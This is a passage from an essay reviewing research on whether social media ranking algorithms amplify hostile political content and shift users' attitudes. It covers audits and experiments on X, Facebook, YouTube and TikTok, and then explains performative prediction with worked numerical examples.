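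This is the reverse of what Agan and colleagues found on Facebook, where people's stated wishes favoured their own race or religion less than the ranking did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be more deliberate than racial or religious bias, in which case giving people time to think wouldn't remove it. The small pool of posts may also have contributed to their result. Engagement-based ranking had picked about half of them, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side. When the researchers broke ties against posts with out-group animosity instead of at random, they greatly reduced the amplification of hostile posts without showing readers more posts from their own side.

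### X after the 2024 election

A later audit suggests that the amplification continued after Twitter became X. For *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days, starting on the day of the US presidential election in November 2024. A language model operated each account according to one of 14 personas based on census data and a survey of political types. It could like a post, follow its author, read the replies or move on. Over more than 200,000 views, the ranked feed contained more toxic, polarizing and political posts than the chronological one.

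The personas never changed, so the ranking could amplify this material without first changing anybody's tastes. But a language model's imitation of a conservative pensioner using X may be a caricature, and because the ranked feed responds to what an account does, that could also affect the feed the account received.

The ranked feed amplified right-leaning posts too, but not left-leaning ones. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which Twitter's own researchers randomly assigned about 2 million users to a chronological feed. They found that the ranking favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources over left-leaning ones, but found no evidence that it favoured extreme groups. A feed could favour one party's posts without amplifying hostility, since those posts need not be hostile.

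### Posts that clash with users' values

A post can also conflict with a user's values without attacking anyone. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied such conflicts among 715 American X users in September and October 2024. Participants stated their own values, and a language model scored the posts in their feeds, using a standard psychological list of 19 basic values such as tradition, caring and societal security. The researchers estimated which values made a post more likely to reach the ranked feed. They looked only at posts from followed accounts, so posts from strangers can't explain the result.

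They then compared each person's ordering of the 19 values with the ordering in the feed, using a rank correlation that runs from 1 (the same order) to −1 (the reverse order). The correlation was 0.302 for posts by the accounts people followed, so people mostly followed accounts that shared their values. For the values the ranking amplified, it was −0.150. X was more likely to promote posts that expressed tradition, obedience to rules or societal security, and less likely to promote posts about caring or concern for everyone.

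The ranking conflicted more with Democrats' values (correlation of −0.229) than with Republicans' (−0.041). A replication found a negative correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). The difference between the parties appeared both times, but it's unclear whether the ranking conflicts with Republicans' values at all.

A negative correlation also doesn't mean that X's ranking selected posts to clash with each user's values. The main amplification estimates describe X's users in general. If the ranking showed everyone more posts expressing tradition and security, the feed would clash more with a typical Democrat's values than with a typical Republican's, even if the system had learned nothing about either of them.

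Epstein and colleagues propose another explanation, based on replies. People tended to like and repost posts that matched their values, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41. For replies, the correlation was close to zero (0.056 among Republicans and −0.070 among Democrats). X gave replies much more weight than likes, so if a Democrat argues with posts she disagrees with, the system could show her more of them, and she could then reply to those too.

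This is a plausible feedback loop, but the evidence for it is thin. Replies made up 6.8 percent of engagement, and the paper reports 961 engagement events from 149 people. If the percentage refers to those events, the analysis is based on about 65 replies. The researchers also recorded the replies in the 24 hours after they collected the feeds, so the replies can't have caused those feeds and can only indicate people's habits. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said that X may simply have more right-wing content, or that Democrats may be more inclined to engage with posts they disagree with.

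Scoring posts for values is difficult too. In *Measuring Value Expressions in Social Media Posts* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 people rated 5,211 posts and often disagreed about which values a post expressed. An off-the-shelf language model's ratings agreed with theirs even less. The team therefore trained a model to predict how a particular person would read a post, and people agreed with its predictions more than they agreed with each other.

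Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the 2026 study by confirming that angry replies had led to more "ragebait". According to 404 Media, Bier said that X had recently given predicted replies to friends' posts a fifteenfold boost, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The studies by Epstein and colleagues and by Morosini and colleagues both used data from 2024, so they can't be used to confirm this.

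### Facebook's change of 2018

All these audits compare different selections of existing posts, so they miss any effect that a ranking rule has on what people write. Facebook's internal documents suggest that this effect can be large.

In January 2018, Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would rank its News Feed to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes the point system Facebook used to measure the change's success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment earned 30. The company said the change was for users' well-being, but employees were also worried that comments, likes and reshares had declined during 2017. In tests, the new ranking slowed the decline in comments.

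An argument in the comments earns a post a lot of points under such a system. Jonah Peretti, the head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook about this later in 2018. He pointed to a BuzzFeed post mocking white people that had received 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed or arguing about race. Facebook's data scientists warned in memos that the heavy weight on reshares favoured toxic and false material.

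Political parties told Facebook that they had adapted to the ranking change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the change had increased negative posts from half of its output to 80 percent. Parties in Spain said they had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement, and that they tried to avoid such attacks, but "you use what works". If parties write more attacks, chronological feeds become more hostile too. An audit could then find no difference between ranked and chronological feeds even though the ranking rule had made both more hostile.

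Most of this evidence consists of what interested parties told Facebook. BuzzFeed had lost 13 percent of its traffic in the first half of 2018, and a political party that runs a hostile campaign may want to blame an algorithm for it. Hagey and Horwitz also cite a security firm's finding that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43 percent in 15 months. But that period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in late 2017, before Facebook changed its ranking.

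The memos also recorded some benefits. Users found posts from close contacts more meaningful, and those posts were more trustworthy than material from distant acquaintances. Facebook's data scientists tested a smaller boost for posts that people were likely to comment on or reshare further down a chain of shares. This reduced false content, and Facebook adopted the change for political and health posts in spring 2020. Zuckerberg declined to extend it to other topics if that would reduce engagement. These tests are better evidence that the weights mattered than the parties' complaints are, although the reported result was about false content, not hostility.

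A Facebook spokesman replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, some of which had been growing for decades. This doesn't contradict the narrower claim by the company's researchers that the new weights rewarded divisive posts.

### Extreme channels on YouTube

Research on YouTube has focused on whether recommendations lead people to extremist videos. Early studies tended to find that they do. *Systematic review*, a survey of research on YouTube's recommendations and problematic content, includes seven studies of extremist material, six of which implicated the recommender.

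Records of what real users watched suggest that viewers' own attitudes and choices matter more than recommendations. For *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022) had 1,181 Americans install a browser extension in the second half of 2020 that recorded the YouTube videos they watched and the recommendations beside each one. The researchers used expert lists of 290 extremist channels, such as those of white nationalists, and 322 "alternative" channels, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalized. A small group of people who already had high racial and gender resentment accounted for most of the viewing of these channels. Many subscribed to the channels or followed links from other sites. Only 3 percent of the participants who subscribed to none of the channels watched a video from one after a recommendation.

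Chen and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. YouTube had changed its recommender in 2019 to promote fewer borderline videos, so the figures don't show what happened before then, and the most susceptible people may already have found these channels. The recommender may also have first introduced viewers to the channels they subscribe to. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* points out that studies of this type don't rule this out.

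*Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations* also found little escalation when automated accounts followed a trail of recommendations. It scored videos from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right). The average moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very left-wing accounts and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very right-wing ones, so both received strongly partisan recommendations from the start.

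The YouTube results are compatible with the findings on X. A feed could show millions of people somewhat more attacks by ordinary politicians without leading many of them to white nationalists. A study of extremist channels wouldn't count those attacks, and an average over twenty posts from each user would reveal little about the few people who watch extremists for hours.

### Platforms and countries with little evidence

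TikTok is harder to audit because its main feed consists almost entirely of recommendations, so auditors can't use the accounts people follow as a natural baseline. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 tests with automated accounts in New York, Texas and Georgia. They had most of the accounts watch up to 400 videos favouring one party, then recorded what TikTok recommended. Both Democratic and Republican accounts got more videos attacking the other party than praising their own. Attacks on an account's own party made up 14.2 percent of partisan recommendations for Democratic accounts, compared with 5.8 percent for Republican accounts.

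TikTok's ranking may have favoured attacks, or its users may have posted more of them. When Ibrahim and colleagues simulated recommenders that relied only on visible engagement, such as likes and views, the simulations didn't reproduce the full lean towards Republican content. But the researchers couldn't determine whether the ranking rules, the supply of videos or something else caused the lean. They could classify only the videos with transcripts, about 23 percent of the total. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) argues that outside auditors should draw only correlational conclusions when they don't have the platform's cooperation.

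The large experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram took place during the 2020 US election, and neither platform seems to have had a public audit of hostility like the one by Milli and colleagues. Facebook's documents on the 2018 change are informative, but they describe a ranking system the company has since altered.

The audits by Milli, Epstein, Morosini, Chen and Ibrahim and their colleagues all used American participants or accounts that posed as Americans. The out-group is easier to identify in a country with two large parties than in one with ten, or one where the main division is religious or ethnic. The audit in India by Agan and colleagues didn't measure hostility. Facebook's documents contain complaints from political parties in Poland, Spain, Taiwan and India, but no comparison of feeds in those countries. By 2020, Facebook was reducing the boost for likely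 reshares more broadly in Ethiopia and Myanmar, but outside researchers don't appear to have measured how much hostility its ranking added in either country.

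## Do ranked feeds change political attitudes and group feeling?

Milli and colleagues found that Twitter's ranked feed contained more attacks on political rivals than a chronological one, and that readers felt slightly colder towards the other side just after reading the ranked feed's political posts. That feeling might not have lasted the day, so to look for longer effects, researchers have randomly assigned people to different feeds for days, weeks or months and asked about their politics. The largest experiments, on Facebook and Instagram, found almost no change. Two later experiments on X did find changes, but one found them in people's views on issues and the other in their feelings about the opposing party.

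### Three experiments during the 2020 election

In 2020 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, worked with 17 outside academics on experiments around the US presidential election. Meta covered the research costs but did not pay the academics, and it had no right to block their results. The team recruited users through invitations at the top of their feeds. From 24 September to 23 December, the team changed the feeds of a random subset of these users and kept the usual ranking for the rest.

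One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Another removed posts that users had reshared from other accounts. A third, described in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), moved down everything from friends, pages and groups that seemed to share the user's politics. The table shows how each change affected what people saw on Facebook. The sample sizes for the first two experiments come from Princeton SPIA's *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election* (2023). Details of their effects on the feed come from the research team's press release, which appears in Scimex's *Facebook and Instagram 'echo chambers' may not be driving our political polarisation*.

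| Change to the feed | Participants | Effect on what people saw on Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| Chronological order | About 23,000 on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram | Political content up 15 percent, content from untrustworthy sources up 69 percent, uncivil content down 43 percent |
| No reshared posts | About 23,000 on Facebook | Political news down by more than half, content from untrustworthy sources down 31 percent |
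| Fewer posts from like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook | Like-minded sources down from 54 to 36 percent of views, uncivil content down from 3.15 to 2.81 percent |

None of the three changes had a significant effect on affective polarization or issue polarization. The researchers had expected the chronological feed to reduce both, according to *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023). The chronological feed did reduce the time people spent on Facebook by about a fifth. Removing reshares reduced participants' knowledge of the news, because more of the reshared news came from trustworthy sources than from untrustworthy ones.

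Nyhan and colleagues measured eight political outcomes after the election, including affective polarization, extremity of views and belief in false claims. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 standard deviations of zero. If the gap between people's ratings of the two parties has a standard deviation of 30 points, 0.03 standard deviations is about one point on a 100-point scale. The eighth estimate, for votes and views of the candidates, was 0.056 and less precise. The team also estimated effects for subgroups, such as people with strong views or little political knowledge, and none of the 272 estimates was significant.

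With samples this large, the experiments would probably have detected even a small average effect, but the changes to people's feeds may have been too mild to produce one. On an average day, people in the control group saw 267 posts, 143 of them from like-minded sources, while people in the treatment group saw 255, 92 of them from like-minded sources. That is a big reduction, but political content made up only 6.9 percent of what the median Facebook user saw, so most of the missing posts probably weren't political. Views of uncivil posts fell by only 1.24 a day.

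When people in the treatment group did see a post from a like-minded source, they were more likely than people in the control group to comment on it or share it. Those reactions would have counted in favor of putting the missing posts back if a recommender had learned from them.

All three experiments also changed individual users' feeds while the rest of the platform stayed the same. Iyer notes that people with a chronological feed still saw posts from friends whose own feeds Facebook was ranking. *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (Clementson, 2026) argues that ranking also teaches people what kind of post will spread, as some political parties said of Facebook's 2018 change. Comparing an experiment's two groups can't reveal this effect, because both read the resulting posts.

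### Facebook's emergency measures

Around the November election, Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. The paper on the chronological feed did not report these changes. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) argue that the changes make the paper's results misleading, because the ranked feed was the control condition and Meta changed it halfway through the experiment.

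In the original paper, untrustworthy content made up a 40.9 percent smaller share of the ranked feed than of the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the emergency measures may account for a considerable part of this difference, so it may overstate how much Facebook's ranking normally protects people from misinformation. They used a separate Meta dataset to track views of news from trustworthy and untrustworthy outlets over the year around the experiment. The untrustworthy share of news views was about 24 percent lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021 than in the rest of the year.

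A rough calculation shows how large that part could be. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24 percent throughout the experiment, then without them that share would have been 0.591 / 0.76, or about 78 percent of the chronological feed's. The ranked feed would still have contained less untrustworthy content, but 22 percent less instead of 41. The correction would be smaller because the first 40 days of the experiment came before the election. But a surge of false claims after the election may have hidden some of the measures' effect. The two papers also defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues used ratings of news outlets, while the original paper's definition covered any post by a user with two or more reports for misinformation.

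The original researchers replied that their results were always relative to the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that their overall conclusions stand, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*. They had warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. Meta told the editor of *Science* that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, a further critique, objects that none of the project's original papers explicitly mentioned the measures.

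Bagchi and colleagues measured misinformation, not hostility, so we can't tell from their figures whether the measures affected polarization. But Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* reports that some of the measures demoted posts that Facebook's software rated as likely to be hate speech or incitement to violence. The ranked feed in the chronological feed experiment was therefore probably less hostile than usual, which would make any benefit of the chronological feed harder to detect. Even so, the ranked feed contained more uncivil content than the chronological one. This problem should affect the experiment on like-minded sources less because both of its groups used ranked feeds, although the measures may have left fewer hostile posts for it to remove.

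### Turning X's algorithm on and off

The Facebook experiments took something away from people who, in most cases, had used the platform for years. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested the effects of both adding and removing a ranking algorithm. In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one. Working without X's involvement, the researchers recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

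Of the 4,965 people who finished, 3,759 had been using the ranked feed beforehand and 1,206 the chronological one. The researchers compared people who switched feeds only with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. The table shows the effects in standard deviations. For political attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative position.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
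|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Belief that the criminal investigations of Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 (not significant) |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | +0.12 | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

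A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the index to about the 55th percentile. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and 4.7 points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans care about, such as immigration and crime.

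X's algorithm therefore seems to have moved people to the right without making them like the other party less. The shift appears to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed, so it may have left Republicans and Democrats slightly further apart on Trump and Ukraine. However, Gauthier and colleagues say their sample is too small to test reliably whether the effect differed by party.

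### Why turning the algorithm off may not undo its effects

The algorithm appeared to move people to the right, but people who turned it off did not move back. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom they followed. Its ranked feed showed people posts by activists they had never heard of. People who switched it on became more likely to follow conservative activists, and people who switched it off did not unfollow the accounts they already followed.

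At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had spent seven weeks with the algorithm would have contained a larger share of posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting. The difference was 9 percentage points, or 60 percent, though the margin of error is wide (2.6 to 15.5 points).

Suppose, using similar numbers, that 15 of every 100 posts in a woman's chronological feed are conservative. She switches the algorithm on, and the ranking adds 3. Over the next few weeks she follows new accounts that add another 9, bringing the total to 27. If a researcher then switches the algorithm off, the total falls only to 24, because she still follows those accounts. The experiment therefore measures the effect of the 3 posts and misses the effect of the other 9.

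Experiments that only switch an algorithm off show what happens when people who have used it for years stop, but keep the friends, pages and opinions they acquired in the meantime. They therefore can't show that the algorithm never had an effect. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't capture the effects of earlier Facebook use. However, they found no sign that the results differed by how long people had been on Facebook, which is some evidence against the idea that long-standing users' views had become impossible to change.

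The evidence for this explanation is indirect. No one in the X experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, so the researchers did not observe the effect persisting in the same people. They also did not randomize whom people followed, so the new accounts might have changed people's opinions, or people might have followed them because their opinions had already changed.

The people in the two halves of the experiment also differed from the start. The ranked feed was X's default, so anyone on the chronological feed had chosen it. These people were somewhat older, more educated and more likely to use X for news. The asymmetry remained when the researchers reweighted the groups to match on such characteristics, but they couldn't adjust for personality. Someone who has chosen to avoid an algorithm may react to it differently from someone who has never thought about it.

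Gauthier and colleagues point out that people who leave a platform lose the accounts they follow as well as the ranking, so their theory predicts larger effects from leaving. Two earlier experiments give the theory some support. In one, people who left Facebook in 2018 scored lower on an index of political polarization, although the index also counted how often they had seen news that explained each party's point of view. In the other, part of the Meta project, some participants left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks before the 2020 election. Leaving Facebook seemed to reduce support for Trump, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

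The theory doesn't explain why the Facebook experiments found no effect on affective polarization. Followed accounts can explain why turning X's algorithm on affected views on policy and the news differently from turning it off, but neither change altered affective polarization.

### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) changed the position of hostile political posts in people's feeds on X rather than replacing the whole feed. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025. The researchers built a browser extension that intercepted each participant's ranked feed and used a language model to score its political posts while the page loaded. The model checked each post for eight features, including hostility towards the other party, support for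 political violence, opposition to working with the other party and support for undemocratic practices. A post that expressed at least four counted as hostile.

The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans in July and August 2024. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. Over the next seven days, in one experiment with 727 people, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for a random subset. In a second experiment, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics. The researchers took these posts from other participants' feeds. The control groups used the same extension but saw their normal feeds.

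The day after the experiment ended, people who had seen fewer hostile posts rated supporters of the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than the control group did. People who had seen more rated them 2.48 degrees colder. The effects were similar for Democrats and Republicans. Both confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first and 0.17 to 4.79 for the second), so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are more convincing, because both experiments moved people in the predicted direction and short surveys inside the feed found effects of about the same size. Most participants said they hadn't noticed the extension affecting their experience, so they were probably not just giving answers they thought the researchers wanted.

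Piccardi and colleagues compare the effect to about three years' worth of the long-term rise in affective polarization in the United States. This comparison indicates the size of the effect but not how long it lasts. When asked inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts rated themselves about 5 points less angry and 4 points less sad on a 100-point scale, and people who saw more hostile posts reported similar increases in anger and sadness. By the final survey, there was no significant difference in any emotion. The change in warmth was still present the next day, but the researchers did not test whether it lasted a month.

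The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent on X, likes or reposts. The Decoder's article on the published version of what appears to be the same experiment reported less time and fewer likes. The differences in the 2024 version were in the direction expected if hostile posts increase engagement, so the two accounts may differ more on statistical significance than on what users did.

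### Why changing one kind of post can matter more than changing the feed

When Facebook users switched to a chronological feed, they saw fewer uncivil posts but more political posts and more from untrustworthy sources. If seeing fewer uncivil posts warmed people towards the other party and the other two changes cooled them, the effects could have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues left most of the feed unchanged, so their experiment had fewer changes that could offset each other.

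The X experiment also reduced hostile content much more than the Facebook experiment on like-minded sources did. Participants on X viewed an average of 158 posts a day, of which about 17 (10.6 percent) were hostile, and the extension cut those by about 15 (91 percent). The Facebook experiment cut uncivil posts by 1.24 a day. These figures are only roughly comparable because the platforms differ and "uncivil" and "hostile" are different categories. But the difference may explain why a big change in who people heard from could have less effect than a smaller change in what they read. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, made a similar point in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*. He said that changing people's exposure to different ideologies often does little, whereas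 targeting animosity has a measurable effect.

The number of hostile posts can't be the whole explanation, though. In the second experiment, participants saw only 23 percent more hostile posts, or about four more a day, yet the effect was as large as that of removing fifteen a day. The added posts all came from the participant's own side, and these might make people feel colder towards the other party than a mixture of attacks from both sides would. The similarity could also be due to chance, since both estimates are imprecise.

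The participants differed as well. Piccardi and colleagues excluded people whose feeds contained little politics, and about a third of the posts the remaining participants saw were political. They also ran the experiment in the summer when Trump was shot and Biden withdrew from the presidential race. The effect might be smaller for people who see little politics, because their feeds contain few hostile posts, and in a calmer year, when people might react less to such posts. Daniel Gayo Avello of the University of Oviedo noted in the same collection of comments that participants also had to use X in a desktop browser and be willing to install an extension.

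The two experiments on X are harder to reconcile with each other than with the Facebook ones. Milli and colleagues found extra animosity in Twitter's ranked feed in early 2023, so switching to that feed in the summer should have exposed people to more hostile posts for seven weeks. But Gauthier and colleagues found that the switch had no effect on affective polarization. In the other experiment, a year later, a few extra hostile posts a day for one week were apparently enough to affect it.

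The studies may disagree because the effect fades or people get used to the hostility. A survey the day after a week of extra attacks might detect a reaction that has worn off by the seventh week. Another possible reason is that the ranked feed changed much else besides the number of hostile posts, adding entertainment and removing more than half of the posts from news organizations. Finally, Piccardi and colleagues' estimates may be too high. If the true effect of removing hostile posts is near the bottom of their range, at a fifth of a degree, the studies hardly disagree.

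A direct test would compare both kinds of change on the same platform at the same time. Some participants would get a chronological feed, some the ranked feed, and some the ranked feed without its hostile posts. Surveys after one week, seven weeks and several months could show whether the effect fades.

### What the experiments measured about identity

If hostile posts make party membership more salient, as self-categorization theory predicts, people may also grow more attached to their party. Nyhan and colleagues write in their introduction that even nonpolitical posts could strengthen attachment to the in-group if they reinforce identity, so they reduced all content from like-minded sources, not just news. But none of their eight main outcomes measures how strongly people identify with their party or how often they think of themselves as members of it.

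Piccardi and colleagues asked how people felt about the out-group and how angry, sad, calm or excited they were. Gauthier and colleagues came closest to measuring identity by asking about partisanship, which did not change in either direction. Still, people can keep the same party label while thinking about it more often. Gauthier and colleagues also asked whether the investigations of Trump were an attack on people like the respondent, which touches on group identity. But they combined this question with others about the rule of law and democracy, so the combined result can't be read as a change in identity.

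None of these experiments therefore provides direct evidence about identity salience. Researchers could fairly easily measure strength of identification in a survey, for example by asking people how important being a Democrat is to their sense of who they are. Salience is harder to measure because asking about someone's party brings the party to mind. Researchers could instead ask people to describe themselves in a few words, before any mention of politics, and count how many name a party or an ideology. They would need to ask while people are using the feed and again weeks later, since the effect might be gone by the final survey, as the anger was in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment.

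## If predictions change people, what does a learned preference measure?

The experiments on X suggest that a feed can change people a little. If it also changes how they react to posts, it changes the data the platform uses to train its next model. That model may predict reactions very well and still be a poor guide to what people would have wanted if the feed had not changed them.

Economists worried about predictions that change behaviour long before recommender systems existed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the problem to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast changes what people do and so undermines itself. In the 1950s Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a published forecast can still come true when people react to it. If the forecast and the outcome both lie between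 0 and 1, and the outcome depends on the forecast without sudden jumps, then at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Simon was thinking of elections, where a forecast might draw voters towards the leader or the underdog. Such a forecast would be correct partly because the forecaster understood the voters and partly because the forecast changed how they voted.

### A model that influences its own data

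Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever model a company deploys. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) dropped this assumption and started the field that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner survey.

They write θ (theta) for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Once a company deploys the model, people respond to it, and the resulting data follow a distribution D(θ). For a feed, D(θ) describes how often each combination of user, post and reaction occurs when that model does the ranking. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on one data point z, such as a post and a user's reaction to it. The performative risk is the model's average loss on the data that its own deployment produces:

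PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ) over z drawn from D(θ)

The parameters appear twice because the model both makes the predictions and influences the reactions it has to predict.

A model is performatively stable if it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of any available model, with each model judged on the data its own deployment produces. Engineers can check for stability by retraining on current data and seeing whether the model changes. Optimality is much harder to check. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that it requires comparing the model with every alternative, each on the data that alternative would produce.

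Most platforms retrain. Perdomo and colleagues describe this as a sequence in which each new model minimizes the average loss on the data that the previous model produced. If the sequence settles, it ends at a stable model.

### An illustration with hostile posts

Consider an invented user, and let θ be the system's prediction of the probability that she reacts to a hostile post. A higher prediction means that she sees more of these posts. Suppose that seeing more of them also makes her more likely to react to each one, so that her actual probability of reacting is

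p = 0.3 + 0.5θ

The 0.3 is her appetite for hostile posts without any influence from the system, and the 0.5 is the strength of that influence.

The system starts with a prediction of 0. She reacts to 30 percent of the few hostile posts she sees, so retraining raises the prediction to 0.3. She now sees more of them and reacts to 45 percent. The next predictions are 0.45, 0.525 and 0.5625, approaching 0.6. At 0.6, retraining no longer changes the prediction, because 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

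The final prediction is exactly right, yet half of the appetite it reports comes from the system. Nobody could discover this from the final prediction and reaction rate alone, because very different users can end up with the same numbers:

| Probability of reacting | Prediction after repeated retraining | Appetite without the system's influence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 + 0.5θ | 0.6 | 0.3 |
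| 0.06 + 0.9θ | 0.6 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 − 0.5θ | 0.6 | 0.9 |

The user in the last row gets tired of hostile posts as she sees more of them, so the system underestimates how much she originally wanted to see them. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, call a feedback loop self-fulfilling if predictions lead to more of the predicted outcome, and self-negating if they lead to less. A learned preference can therefore overestimate or underestimate what someone wanted beforehand.

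### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the model. Their condition uses three quantities:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data. If two models' parameters differ by some distance, the distributions they produce differ by at most ε times that distance. The difference between distributions is the earth mover's distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one into the other.
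- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the parameters move away from their best value.
- β (beta) limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data or the parameters change.

If ε is less than γ/β, there is exactly one stable model, and retraining converges to it from any starting point. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

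In the illustration, suppose the loss is the squared error (y − θ)², where y is 1 if the user reacts and 0 if she does not. Then γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1. Raising the prediction by 0.1 raises her probability of reacting by 0.05, so ε is 0.5. The distance to the stable prediction should halve each time, and it does, falling from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15.

Above the threshold, retraining can fail to settle. In an example by Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 1 if the prediction is below one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining alternates between predictions of 0 and 1 forever. An audience that likes a type of post only while it is rare could behave this way.

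A system's influence on people can be weak enough for the theorem to guarantee convergence and still change them substantially. For the user in the table with p = 0.06 + 0.9θ, ε is 0.9, which is below the threshold, but nine tenths of her final appetite comes from the system.

### Reducing error by changing the user

A stable prediction also may not have the lowest error. In the first illustration, the stable prediction of 0.6 has an average squared error of 0.24. If the system instead predicts 1, the user sees even more hostile posts and reacts to 80 percent of them. The prediction is now wrong by 1 for a fifth of the posts and exactly right for the rest, so the average squared error falls to 0.20. The error is lower even though the system overstates her probability of reacting, because her reactions have become easier to predict.

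Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits the model better to current data, from steering, which changes the data. If the user's behaviour stayed at 60 percent, moving the prediction from 0.6 to 1 would raise the error from 0.24 to 0.40. But the new prediction changes her behaviour, which lowers the error to 0.20. An engineer who tested the new prediction on logged data would see only the increase to 0.40 and reject the prediction.

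Ordinary retraining treats each round's data as fixed, so it doesn't look for ways to reduce error by changing people's behavior. A learner that accounted for its own influence would find them, but it would not always push people towards hostility. Suppose a user reacts to hostile posts with probability p = 0.1 + 0.5θ, where θ is the predicted probability. Retraining settles on a prediction of 0.2, with an expected squared error of 0.16. Predicting 0 instead leaves her reacting to 10 percent of hostile posts and lowers the error to 0.10. Squared error is lower when people are more predictable, whether they react to nearly all hostile posts or almost none. A system that maximizes long-term engagement has a different incentive.

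Perdomo and colleagues also proved that the distance between stable and optimal models is at most 2Lε/γ, where L limits how much the loss can change when the data change. In the first illustration L is 1, so the limit is 0.5, which allows a large gap on a scale from 0 to 1. The actual distance between the predictions of 0.6 and 1 is 0.4.

### Retraining towards the worst model

In *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) showed that retraining can even converge to the model with the highest performative risk. In their example, this happens when the strength of the model's influence, ε, is between γ/(2β) and γ/β. This is weak enough for retraining to converge, but strong enough that the only stable model is the worst one. They compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their ideas, even though those ideas might fail elsewhere.

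Another invented user shows how this could happen in a feed. She has little interest of her own in hostile posts, but the feed influences her strongly, so p = 0.1 + 0.8θ. With squared error, the range for ε is 0.5 to 1, and her ε is 0.8.

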